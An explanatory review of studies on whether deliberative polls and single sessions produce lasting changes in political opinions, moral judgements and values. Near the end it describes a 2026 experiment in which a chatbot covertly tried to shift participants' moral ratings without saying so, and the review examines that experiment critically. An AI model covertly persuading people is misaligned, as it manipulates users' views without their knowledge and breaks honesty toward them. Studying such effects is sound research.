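In September 2019, 523 registered American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas for an event called America in One Room. They discussed five issues in groups of about 13 and put questions to panels of experts with different views. The survey organisation NORC also recruited a control group of 844 voters, who answered the same policy questions as the participants but did not attend. Ten months later, in July 2020, 491 of the participants answered the policy questions again, which is very low attrition for such a long gap. James Fishkin, a political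 scientist who helped develop deliberative polling, and four colleagues describe the follow-up in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects*.

Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10. Fishkin and colleagues took the 26 that most sharply divided Republicans from Democrats and turned the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table shows participants' average scores and, in the last column, the retained share, not adjusted for the control group.

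| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 92% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | −62% |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

Over the weekend, participants moved left on immigration and right on the economy. Republican support for the most hard-line immigration proposals changed by about 40 percentage points. But on the three issues where average opinion moved by half a point or more, over 70% of the change had disappeared by the following summer.

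The figures for health and the environment are less informative because the immediate changes were small. Opinion on health moved by only 0.24 points, with a margin of error of about 0.15, so the 92% could easily be far too high or too low.

Over all 26 proposals, participants were still 0.09 points to the left of where they had started. But this change was no longer clearly different from the change in the control group, who had not gone to Dallas. Fishkin and colleagues therefore conclude that the long-term effects "appear to wash out".

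The weekend could have had a small lasting effect that the survey failed to detect, a possibility that Druckman and Nelson's experiment on framing also left open. If opinions varied about as much in the control group as among participants, the margin of error on the comparison would be roughly 0.09 points, or a third of the immediate change.

Individual participants also moved in ways the averages don't show. Over the weekend, people who started on the conservative side of the middle range tended to move left, and people on the liberal side tended to move right. Regression to the mean is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the control group hardly changed. By July, both sets of participants had drifted back towards their own starting points, as Kiley and Vaisey's settled dispositions model predicts. Hostility towards the other party, which had fallen over the weekend, also returned.

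Fishkin and colleagues point out that participants went home to their usual friends and news sources during an unusually bitter election campaign. They also argue that participants' later return to their earlier views does not undermine a consultation, because its purpose is to learn what people conclude while the arguments are fresh.

### Different votes a year later

In October 2020, just before the presidential election, the researchers asked both groups how they would vote. In the control group, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points, close to the actual result. Among participants, Biden's lead was 28.2 points. Participants were also more likely to say they would vote for one of the two (91% against 86%). The big difference in votes is strange because the weekend's effect on policy opinions had largely disappeared, and political scientists usually expect votes to be harder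 to change than policy opinions.

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects* attributes these effects to a "civic awakening", in which deliberation left people more interested in politics and they then thought about the election differently. Compared with the control group, participants followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think they had political opinions worth listening to. They also became better at naming the party that controlled each house of Congress. They had been no better at this when they left Dallas, so they seem to have learned it by paying more attention to politics afterwards. All these differences were largest among people with middling policy scores, who had been the least engaged at the start.

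The main weakness of this account is that the two groups differed before the weekend. The control group's average policy score was 0.33 points more conservative than the participants', a bigger gap than the 0.27 points that participants moved in Dallas. The control group's share of people with no education beyond high school was also 11 percentage points higher, and its share of Republicans was 5 points higher. Fishkin and colleagues show that these gaps stayed about the same from survey to survey, which rules out attrition as the cause of the difference in votes, but the gaps themselves can still account for part of that difference.

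They also tried to correct for the starting differences. They built a statistical model of how people in the control group intended to vote, based on their characteristics before the weekend, including party and opinions of Trump and Biden, and used it to predict how participants would vote. The predictions were about right for most participants, but among those with policy scores between 3 and 5, more people supported Biden than predicted, especially those without a college degree. This is better evidence than the raw comparison, and it suggests a real effect on a group of moderately liberal voters rather than a swing across the whole sample.

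A further analysis estimated how much each part of the civic awakening contributed to the effect on votes. Attention to the campaign, confidence in one's opinions and political knowledge all made people more likely to say they would vote, but did not clearly make them more likely to choose Biden. The leftward shift over the weekend increased support for Biden by about 2 percentage points overall and 6 points in the middle group. Biden's support was 14.9 points higher among participants than in the control group, so the shift accounts for only a small part of the gap. These estimates assume that nothing unmeasured influenced both a person's engagement and their vote, which is implausible for people who agreed to spend a weekend discussing politics.

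The researchers checked some other explanations. Participants and controls with similar policy opinions gave similar ratings to the federal government's response to COVID-19, so the pandemic does not seem to have affected the groups differently. The two groups also started with similar attitudes towards people who disagreed with them. The results barely changed when the researchers repeated the analysis with official voting records. The weekend probably made some people more politically active, but the number of votes it changed is much less certain, and the difference between 28.2 and 3.8 points almost certainly exaggerates it.

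### Later events in the same series

A later event covered voting rights and how the United States runs its elections. More than 500 people took part in a weekend's worth of video discussions on an online platform with an automated moderator. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's follow-up report on democratic reform, *America in One Room*, gives results from about three months later. The table shows the percentage of all participants who agreed with each position, again without subtracting any change in the control group.

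| Position | Before | End of the event | Three months later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions after prison | 50 | 65 | 58 | 53% |
| Do not let party representatives challenge voters' eligibility at the polls | 49 | 72 | 59 | 43% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44 | 53 | 49 | 56% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57 | 64 | 64 | 100% |
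| Make chief electoral officers non-partisan professionals | 49 | 54 | 54 | 100% |
| Keep electing one representative per district | 46 | 40 | 39 | 117% |

These results look much better than those from 2019. Republicans' support for restoring felons' voting rights, for example, rose from 35% to 57% and was still 48% three months later. The summary also reports that the share of participants who thought their political opinions were worth listening to rose from 65% to 75% and had fallen by only one point at the follow-up.

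However, the summary lists only changes in policy opinions that were still statistically significant after three months, compared with the control group. It omits opinions that changed over the weekend and then fully reverted. Selecting results this way makes opinion changes look more durable than they are.

The rule also helps explain why the smallest changes in the table seem to have lasted best. In a sample of 500, a shift of 23 points can lose more than half its size and still be significant, while a shift of 5 points has to keep nearly all of it. If ten proposals each gained 5 points and most of those gains faded, the one or two that didn't would make the list, with a retained share near 100%. The figures for felon voting and eligibility challenges are therefore a better guide to what usually happened, and they suggest that about half of a large change remained after three months.

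The September 2021 event on climate and energy was larger, with 962 participants in 104 online groups and a control group of 661. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) reports that participants' opinions changed on 66 of 72 questions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. The researchers surveyed the participants and the control group again about a year later, before the 2022 congressional elections, but their analysis of that survey covers voting, not whether the policy opinions lasted.

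The researchers found that participants linked climate change to their votes more closely than the control group did. Among people who called climate change extremely important to their vote, participants were about 10% more likely than controls to want Democrats to control Congress. Among those who called it unimportant, participants were 23% less likely to want this. They found no such pattern for crime, which the event had not covered. Participants who had become more worried or better informed about the climate also gave the issue more weight in their vote a year later.

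The comparison is flawed because it sorts people by an answer they gave after the event. Someone who still considers climate change unimportant after a weekend of discussing it is probably a firmer sceptic than someone in the control group who gives the same answer offhand. The two would probably vote differently even if the discussion had changed nobody's vote. The finding that participants gave climate change more weight is more reliable than the finding about which party they supported.

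In July 2024, over 400 first-time voters discussed topics including energy and the regulation of social media. In *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, Siu reports that some of their changes of opinion persisted in surveys before and after that year's election. Participants remained more committed to bipartisan energy policies, and they still preferred teaching young people about social media to restricting their use of it. Siu's summary gives no figures, so we can't tell from it how much of any change remained.

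### Two European polls held before a vote

EuroPolis was the three-day poll that Smets and Isernia used to test Zaller's model. Researchers surveyed its 348 participants four times: at recruitment in April 2009, on arrival, at the end of the event, and in August, about two months after the European elections. The control group of 729 people answered in April and August. The table gives averages on scales from 0 to 10, taken from *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders 2012).

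| | April | On arrival | End of the event | August | Control, April | Control, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to immigration | 5.47 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.79 | 5.08 | 5.10 |
| Climate action over economic growth | 5.87 | 6.29 | 6.65 | 6.32 | 5.56 | 5.80 |
| Importance of immigration | 5.35 | 6.12 | 6.57 | 5.97 | 5.60 | 5.61 |
| Importance of climate change | 7.53 | 7.94 | 8.31 | 8.26 | 7.49 | 7.62 |

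Some of the effect lasted until August. After adjusting for people's initial opinions and backgrounds, Sanders estimates that the event had made participants 0.38 points more favourable to immigration and 0.37 points more favourable to climate action. Participants also came to see the European Union more positively, although the agenda was immigration and climate change. This may be because they enjoyed spending three days with people from other member states.

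The share of the effect that lasted is harder to calculate, because nobody surveyed the control group at the end of the event. In August, participants' average on climate action was 0.45 points above its April level and the control group's was 0.24 points above, a difference of 0.21. The retained share is 27% (0.21 out of 0.78) if the control group's entire rise came after the event, and 39% (0.21 out of 0.54) if it came before. Sanders's adjusted estimate would give a higher figure.

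The survey on arrival showed that more than half of the eventual change on climate action had happened before the discussions began. Participants had received briefing materials and knew they would soon be discussing the subject with strangers, which gave them a reason to read up on it. By August their average was 6.32, almost the same as on arrival (6.29). The change during the event had nearly vanished, and what remained was about equal to the change before arrival. The importance they attached to immigration had fallen below its level on arrival.

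Discussion may have lasting effects as well as reading. On the other two measures, most or all of the change that took place during the event lasted, and attitudes to immigration continued to become more favourable afterwards. But most studies survey people only once before an event, usually weeks ahead, so their estimates of the effect of discussion include any change in opinion before the event began. Participants in an hour-long session may do no preparation.

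Sanders tested five explanations for the changes of opinion: an unusual willingness to change among attendees, greater knowledge, the quality of the discussions, pressure to conform to the small group, and the influence of experts, politicians and other participants. None consistently explained the changes, so anyone who wants to shorten a deliberative poll has little idea which parts to keep.

In 2000, researchers held a deliberative poll in Denmark on whether the country should adopt the euro. According to Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions*, support rose from 45% to 56% and opposition from 37% to 43%, so nearly everyone who had been undecided took a side. Participants learned more than the general public did from the referendum campaign, including arguments against their own position, and they still had this knowledge three months later.

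It is less clear whether their opinions lasted. *Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event* (Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer, 2015) quotes the Danish researchers as saying that participants "reverted somewhat" to their initial opinions. *Evaluating the Short- and Long-term Effects of a Modified Deliberative Poll* (Hall, Wilson and Newman, 2011) cites a later paper by the same researchers that found larger changes after three months than straight after the event. Both could be true if the average moved back while many individuals kept changing their minds in different directions.

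### Hungary a year later

Lengyel and colleagues ran a deliberative poll in and around the Hungarian town of Kaposvár in June 2008. They surveyed 1,514 residents, 108 of whom came to a weekend of discussion about unemployment, the economy and European integration. A year later the researchers surveyed 90 of the participants again, along with a control group of 96 people who had been interested in the event but had not attended. This control group is a better comparison than the general public because its members, like the participants, had considered attending.

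Half of the 20 opinions measured changed significantly over the weekend, but most of these changes later disappeared. The share of participants who thought the government had a duty to provide jobs for everyone fell from 38% to 17%, but was 43% a year later. Support for paying benefits to everyone in need rose from 53% to 80%, then dropped to 59%.

Other changes lasted but also occurred in the control group. For example, participants became steadily more willing to accept higher taxes in return for more government spending, but so did people who had stayed at home. The financial crisis had reached Hungary by then and had probably changed many people's minds. Without the control group, the change would have looked like an effect of the weekend.

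Lengyel and colleagues attribute only two lasting differences to the event. The share of taxes that participants wanted the European Union to distribute rose from 10% to 23% after the weekend and was 19% a year later, while the control group's figure stayed at about 15%. The control group became more hostile to open markets over the year, while participants ended roughly where they had started, so the discussion may have kept participants from becoming more hostile too. With 20 questions and such small groups, chance could also have produced one or two results like these.

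The researchers then added up how far each person's answers had moved over the year, in either direction, on all 20 questions. In a sample of this size, participants had not moved measurably further than the control group. The control group's movement shows how much people's answers shift over a year even without a deliberative weekend.

Participants learned about matters such as the rules for welfare payments and still knew more about them a year later. Meanwhile, the control group had learned more of the figures, such as unemployment rates, perhaps from news about the crisis. After a year, the groups did not differ significantly in overall knowledge. Participants also became less enthusiastic about the event. When the researchers asked again why they had come, participants put less emphasis on learning about employment and more on the money.

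### Smaller groups in Idaho, Ireland and Edmonton

Hall and colleagues' one-day event in Boise, Idaho, is the closest of these studies in length to a short consultation. In April 2009, 61 people heard a presentation on the state's energy options and a panel of experts, and about half of them also joined small-group discussions. Participants rated five energy sources from −5 to +5. The researchers reached 44 of them by telephone roughly eight months later.

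Average opinions hardly moved except on nuclear power, where the average fell from 1.8 to 1.1 and was still 1.2 among those who answered the later survey. Hall and colleagues also counted how many participants switched sides, formed an opinion or became neutral. Between the first survey and the end of the day, the proportion ranged from 2% for energy conservation to 29% for fossil fuels. In the following eight months, it ranged from 5% for renewable energy to 39% for fossil fuels. So people changed their minds about as often after the event as during it, and there is no sign that deliberation made their opinions more stable.

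The researchers had assigned some people to control groups but left them out of this analysis, so it's unclear how much of the switching was ordinary instability. At the event, participants had rated "fossil fuels" as a single category, but 29% of those interviewed later by telephone gave different ratings to coal, oil and natural gas. Their opinions may have become more precise than the question allowed, but researchers using a single rating would record this as missing data or a random change.

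In the interviews, 20 people said they had learned something without changing their preferences, and 12 said that what they learned had changed their minds. Many already knew a good deal about the subject, since 21 of the 61 had studied or worked in energy or a related field. Most people told family or friends about the event, but only two said it had led them to take any political action. People who had joined the small-group discussions changed their opinions no more than people who only heard the experts, but each version of the event had only around 15 people, so the study could have detected only a very large difference.

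Hall and colleagues also describe a one-day event in Ireland, where French and Laver asked people about a proposed waste incinerator. Participants turned strongly against the incinerator on the day, but nine months later their opinions had moved back towards where they started.

A citizens' panel in Edmonton, Canada, had the opposite result. Boulianne, Loptson and Kahane (2018), in *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls*, followed a group that spent 42 hours over six Saturdays in late 2012 discussing the city's energy and climate policies. The panel started with 66 people and finished with 55, who voted on recommendations to the city council. On a four-point scale, average support for promoting renewable energy fell from 3.69 to 3.40 by the last session and was 3.37 six months later. Support for energy-efficient travel, such as cycling and public transport, fell from 3.57 to 3.29 and then to 3.22.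 Neither decline had faded. Opinions on the other three policies did not change significantly.

The only outside comparison is a public opinion poll from the time of the final survey, in which average support was 3.26 for renewable energy and 3.27 for energy-efficient travel. The panel's support started above these levels and ended close to them. The discussions may have made people more aware of the drawbacks. But people who sign up for a climate panel may also be especially enthusiastic when they fill in the first questionnaire, and opinion in the whole city may have cooled over the winter. Boulianne and colleagues acknowledge that they would have needed a public poll alongside each survey of the panel to tell these explanations apart.

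They suggest that the changes lasted because the panel met for so long and had to write recommendations. They also observe that if people move closer to the opinions of those around them, their friends and the news will reinforce the change after they go home. This could apply to much shorter events too. For example, if a group of technology enthusiasts comes to see risks in letting an AI system give teenagers medical advice, and most of their neighbours already worry about those risks, the new opinion has a good chance of lasting. A group that adopts an unpopular opinion will hear objections to it for months.

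### Why the results differ

| Event | Length | Time to follow-up | Comparison group | Policy opinions at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroPolis | 3 days | About 2 months after the elections | 729 people, surveyed twice | Lasting effects, partly faded on climate |
| Danish euro poll | Weekend | 3 months | Yes | Partly reverted |
| Democratic reform | Weekend, online | 3 months | Yes | About half of the largest changes remained |
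| Edmonton panel | 6 days | 6 months | One poll, at follow-up | Two changes out of five, both kept |
| Idaho energy event | 1 day | About 8 months | Left out of the analysis | One average change, mostly kept |
| Irish incinerator event | 1 day | 9 months | Yes | Moved back towards the start |
| America in One Room, 2019 | Weekend | 10 months | 844 people, more conservative at the start | No clear effect left |
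| Kaposvár | Weekend | 1 year | 96 people who had been interested | Two lasting differences out of 20 |

Less of the change in opinion remained when researchers waited longer to survey participants again. All three follow-ups within about three months found some lasting change or, in the Danish case, only partial reversion. In the three conducted after nine months or more, most of the change had disappeared. The experiments on conversations with AI systems showed the same pattern. However, the events differed in many other ways, and no one has surveyed the participants in a single deliberative poll about the same policies at both three months and a year.

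The quality of the comparison probably matters nearly as much. The most durable changes come from Edmonton, where no control group answered the questions more than once. In Kaposvár, comparing participants with a control group reduced the number of lasting changes that could be due to the event, and in the 2019 American data it removed the third of the overall change that had remained. EuroPolis also had a control group, but the changes there survived.

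Differences between issues are harder to interpret. Opinions about ballot audits might last longer than opinions about immigration because campaigns seldom try to change people's minds about audits. The results on democratic reform and the reversion on immigration in the United States fit this explanation, but two other results don't. At EuroPolis, attitudes to immigration were the ones that didn't fade, and the Irish participants reverted to their earlier views on an incinerator, an issue with little connection to party identity. The political climate may explain some of the contrast on immigration. The American participants returned in 2019 to a presidential campaign in which immigration divided the parties, whereas EuroPolis participants had an election a few days later and then a politically quiet summer.

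A longer event does not guarantee a longer effect. The six-day event in Edmonton fits the idea that more time helps, but a weekend in Kaposvár had little lasting effect, and a single day in Idaho was followed by a small, lasting fall in support for nuclear power. An event's total length can also overstate the time spent on each issue. The Dallas weekend covered five issues, in discussions and expert sessions of 90 minutes each. If each issue had one of each, participants spent about three hours on immigration, and most of the change in their views on it was gone ten months later. A one-hour discussion of a single question is therefore closer in length to the Dallas deliberation on immigration than the word "weekend" suggests.

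## How stable moral judgements and basic values are, and whether one session can shift them

Hall and colleagues' study of the Idaho energy event couldn't show how often people would have changed their minds without deliberation. Other researchers have measured the response instability of moral judgements directly, by asking people the same questions several times within days or weeks. Two of these projects grew out of a worry that developers who train AI systems on people's moral choices usually ask each person only once.

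### Moral choices repeated within days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Participants faced 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how many people depended on them. Six pairs came up in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left, to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

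When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, people chose the same patient at least 99% of the time. On the controversial pairs, about 10–18% of answers differed from the person's own usual choice. In the larger of two studies, only 5 of the 52 people chose the same patient every time in each of the six pairs.

These percentages understate how often a person's two answers would differ in a before-and-after survey. Someone who chooses patient A 86% of the time and patient B 14% of the time will give two different answers about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), because either the first or the second answer can be the unusual one.

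Haste doesn't seem to explain the instability. In the larger study, people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, with averages of 13.7 and 9.1 seconds for one pair. They wavered most over close calls. To identify these, Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, using a standard model of choices between two options:

ln(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = *β*₁(A₁ − B₁) + *β*₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

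Here A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature, such as years of life gained, and *β*₁ is the weight the person gives it. When the sum is near zero, the person values the two patients almost equally, and could choose differently each day while still having a consistent outlook. But developers most need advice on close calls like these. A developer doesn't need a session to learn that an AI system shouldn't encourage a teenager to take an overdose, but may need one to set the rule on medical advice to minors, which is a close call for many people.

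The samples were small, with 19 people in one study and 52 in the other after the researchers excluded everyone who gave fewer than half the answers. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with eight features per patient. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, the analysis covers only the 404 who completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

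Keswani and colleagues also tested whether people were answering at random or their views were changing. They trained a model on each person's choices in one session and used it to predict that person's later choices. If people had fixed views and made mistakes at a constant rate, the model would be as accurate in the fourth session as in the second. But among the 153 least stable people, the model made more errors over time in three of four tests. The increase was smaller among everyone else.

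So some people's way of choosing apparently shifted within two weeks. But growing carelessness would also make people harder to predict, and the least stable group answered faster than people who wavered on individual pairs but kept the same overall pattern. The most stable people changed too, but by relying on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them or getting tired, and we can't tell which from choices recorded without reasons.

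People waver on more familiar moral problems as well. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas in which someone could cause one person's death to save five others. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it. About a week later they rated the same dilemmas with the names changed. On average, 49% of the ratings had changed and 14% had crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Those that crossed moved by an average of 3.6 points, too far for a slip between neighbouring answers. More than half of the participants crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma.

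Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong surveyed 241 of the participants a third time to check whether they had changed their judgements because they had thought about the dilemmas during the week and found better reasons. People who had changed their minds for a reason should mostly have kept the new judgement, but those who had crossed the midpoint once had about five times the odds of crossing it again. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Crossing twice means returning to the original side, which both the settled dispositions model and random answering predict.

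There is only weak evidence that general principles are more stable than verdicts on particular cases. Greater stability would be convenient because a value specification consists largely of general statements. People's first and second ratings of the dilemmas had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their exact position relative to the others. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two tests of a questionnaire about general moral principles, where correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.82.

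### How a majority survives unreliable answers

Unstable individual answers can still add up to a stable total. Suppose 60 out of 100 people favour the rule that an AI system should refuse to give medical advice to minors, and everyone has a 15% chance of giving the answer opposite to their settled view. Of the 60 supporters, 51 say yes and 9 say no. Of the 40 opponents, 6 say yes. The survey therefore shows 57% in favour. In general, if *e* is the error rate:

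reported support = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × true support

If the same people answer again a month later and make new errors, about a quarter of them will contradict their earlier answer, but support will still be around 57%. The errors shrink the majority's lead from 20 points to 14 without reversing it. A developer who only wants to know which side is larger can tolerate a lot of this kind of instability.

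This works only if errors are equally common on both sides and people make them independently. If 25% of supporters misreport their view but only 5% of opponents do, reported support is 45 + 2 = 47%, which is no longer a majority. A discussion could easily produce such a pattern, because everyone in the room hears the same confident speaker or has read the same alarming story. Recruiting more participants wouldn't help if they were all exposed to the same influence.

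Even independent errors matter in a small group. If organisers pick 25 people at random from a population in which 60% favour the rule, there is a 15% chance that most of the 25 will oppose it. With a 15% error rate, the chance that most of them will say they oppose it rises to about 24%. With 400 people and the same error rate, that chance is below 1%.

Errors can also change the outcome when a rule needs more than a simple majority. If the threshold is 70%, a rule that 75% of people truly favour will fail, because the survey will show about 68% support.

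In one controversial pair, 52.9% of the choices went to the same patient. Boerstler and colleagues argue that the instability of the answers makes it hard to be certain that the group preferred this patient. But random errors of the kind described above would make a majority look smaller than it is, so 52.9% would imply true support of about 54%. The small sample is a better reason for doubt, since a figure from 52 people could easily be off by ten points.

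Adding up people's answers does not help when an AI system is supposed to follow one person's judgement. If a doctor's decision aid learned from her choices on a single afternoon, its advice would reflect some views that she held only that afternoon.

### Basic values over years

Psychologists use "values" to mean something more general than judgements about kidneys or medical advice. In Shalom Schwartz's theory, the most widely used, values are abstract ideals that guide a person's life, such as security, achievement, benevolence (care for people close to you) and self-direction (freedom to choose for yourself). Schwartz arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides, so someone who comes to care more about security will tend to care less about novelty.

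In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (2022), Leijen, van Herk and Bardi followed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 from 2008 to 2020 and measured nine of these values seven times. For each value, they calculated how closely people kept their rank relative to one another between surveys. The correlation between successive surveys averaged 0.53 and was about the same whether the surveys were one year apart or three. Over the full 12 years it was 0.44.

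Most of the mismatch between neighbouring surveys, which correlate at only 0.53, seems to have been measurement error or passing mood. If it had come from real changes that carried forward, it would have built up from survey to survey, and the correlation after six intervals would be only 0.02 (0.53⁶) instead of the actual 0.44. If all of the mismatch was error or mood, people's underlying values would correlate at about 0.83 over 12 years (0.44 ÷ 0.53). This is a rough calculation, but the pattern resembles the settled dispositions that Kiley and Vaisey found in American opinions.

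Leijen and colleagues also found that younger people's value rankings changed more. The average correlation between a person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 and in 2020 was 0.48 for Millennials and 0.64 for baby-boomers. Even so, *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* reports that Vecchione and colleagues followed young adults for eight years and found "substantial stability". Few other studies can confirm these results. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only a handful that have followed adults' values over time, most of them for three years or less.

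Someone's general preference for safety over freedom may therefore change little in a decade, while their verdict on a close case can change within a week. A developer that asks about values instead of rules, because values are more stable, would still face two problems. A single survey measures an individual's values imprecisely, and two people who both rank safety first can still disagree about whether refusing to answer a frightened teenager makes her safer.

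### Rokeach's self-confrontation experiments

If values are this stable, a single session should hardly affect them. The best-known evidence to the contrary comes from experiments that the social psychologist Milton Rokeach began at Michigan State University in 1966. Rokeach thought that a person has thousands of attitudes but only a few dozen values, which determine many of those attitudes. Changing a value should therefore have wider and longer-lasting effects than changing an attitude. He believed the way to change a value was to show people an inconsistency in their own beliefs that would make them dissatisfied with themselves.

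McLellan (1974) describes the procedure in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, a doctoral thesis written with Rokeach's guidance. The procedure took a single group session of less than an hour. Students ranked 18 values by personal importance and guessed how other students at the university had ranked them. The experimenter then showed them the real average rankings, in which freedom came first and equality eleventh, and remarked that students apparently cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's.

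Next, the students stated their position on the civil rights movement and saw a second table, in which civil rights activists ranked equality above freedom and opponents of the movement ranked equality very low. The experimenter suggested that the opponents wanted freedom only for themselves. The students compared both tables with their own rankings and said how satisfied they were with what they had written. A control group only ranked the values.

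In the main study, Rokeach followed up after three weeks, three to five months, and 15 to 17 months. The students who had gone through the procedure generally ranked freedom and equality higher than before, while the control group showed no similar change. In the two later surveys, their racial attitudes had also become more egalitarian than the control group's. Up to 21 months after the session, they were more likely to take actions such as joining the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. By comparison, the effect of conversations with AI systems had shrunk to 14% of its original size after about ten months.

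But the session was not a deliberation. Brown (1972), in *Attitude Change and Values*, calls what the students heard a "persuasive message", and nobody argued for ranking equality eleventh. The experimenter also made clear, in person, which ranking he thought selfish. Students who remembered this could have ranked equality higher out of politeness whenever they saw the list again. Politeness is a less convincing explanation for joining the NAACP more than a year later.

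The students may also have valued equality all along. McLellan argues that the procedure can work only in a direction that fits how people already see themselves, so an experimenter could not have used it to turn students who thought of themselves as fair-minded against equality. Rokeach acknowledged that many people found the ranking difficult and felt they had done it more or less at random. Someone who placed equality eleventh without much thought and later moved it to fifth may have corrected a careless answer rather than acquired a new value. That correction would still be useful to anyone who wants considered judgements.

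McLellan tested which parts of the session mattered. He randomly assigned 300 students to the full procedure, to one of three versions that each left something out, or to a control group, and surveyed them again four weeks later. Neither value changed significantly in the versions that left out the other students' rankings or the experimenter's interpretation. This counts against simple suggestion, since the experimenter's remarks were not enough without the rankings. Simple conformity doesn't explain the change either, because the other students had ranked equality low.

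In a later dissertation, *Group Influence and Cognitive Consistency as Determinants of Value Change*, Paris was less favourable and judged the support for Rokeach's theory to be limited. Paris compared five conditions, and only the students who faced an inconsistency in their own beliefs raised the importance they gave to equality more than the control group did. These students also did the most in the tests of behaviour, but the difference was not statistically significant. Paris found no sign that other students' opinions had any influence, which is hard to reconcile with McLellan's result.

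In 1979, Rokeach and two colleagues turned the procedure into a half-hour television programme about equality and the environment, *The Great American Values Test*. Stations in one part of Washington state broadcast it, while a comparison city did not receive it. In the following weeks and months, people who had watched without interruption ranked the promoted values higher and gave more money to related causes. But viewers chose whether to watch and whether to keep watching, so those who watched without interruption may already have been more willing to donate. Comparing the cities only partly solves that problem.

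### Recent attempts to change values

Psychologists now mostly use Schwartz's values instead of Rokeach's list. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies that measured people's values before and after events including war, emigration, a course of education or an intervention designed to change values. After interventions, values concerned with other people's welfare changed by an average of 0.51 standard deviations (six samples), and values concerned with one's own success and power changed by 0.50 (three samples).

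These figures are larger than the average changes after education or emigration, but they compare people with their own earlier answers, not with a control group. Pop and David also included studies that tracked people over time without any particular event, and the average changes there were 0.37 and 0.28. Subtracting these leaves about 0.14 and 0.22 for the interventions, and even those estimates are rough, because the studies involved different people and different lengths of time.

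The direction of the changes is also unclear. All the significant averages in the analysis are positive, even for values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, where a rise in one should go with a fall in the other. This may be because the analysis counted the size of each change and ignored its direction. In that case random fluctuation alone would produce a positive average, and the 0.5 would be weak evidence that interventions move values the way their designers intend.

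### Five minutes with a chatbot

A recent experiment seems to show that a much shorter conversation can change moral judgements for at least two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong and gave them eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked for five minutes to a chatbot built on Doubao, a language model from the Chinese company ByteDance, and then rated the same act again.

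In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating without saying so. In the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again. The table shows the average ratings. Only 26 of the 47 had rated any of the discussed acts low enough for the chatbot to argue for a stricter view, so the last two rows cover only those 26.

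| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (same 47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat (same 26 people) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Teng and colleagues report that the effects persisted and even grew. Subtracting the neutral rounds removes much of the apparent growth in leniency and leaves an effect of 0.47 points both times, so 100% of the effect was retained. Full retention would still be exceptional, since the effects of most persuasive messages and chats in earlier experiments shrank within two weeks.

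The weakness is that the chatbot's side depended on the participant's first rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for a randomly chosen side only if it was exactly 5. So it nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, which is also where regression to the mean would take them.

The neutral rounds in the table can't show this because they mix high and low first ratings. If the high ones fall and the low ones rise, the average stays the same. The paper's overall measure of persuasion has the same flaw. It counts any movement towards the middle as a success for the chatbot in the persuasion rounds, but lets rises and falls cancel out in the neutral rounds. Regression to the mean would therefore look like persuasion even if the chatbot had no influence.

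Teng and colleagues reply to this objection in a supplement by splitting the neutral rounds into those with first ratings above 5 and those below. Neither set had changed significantly right after the chat, while the ratings the chatbot had argued about had moved in the intended direction. This is reasonable evidence that the conversations had an immediate effect.

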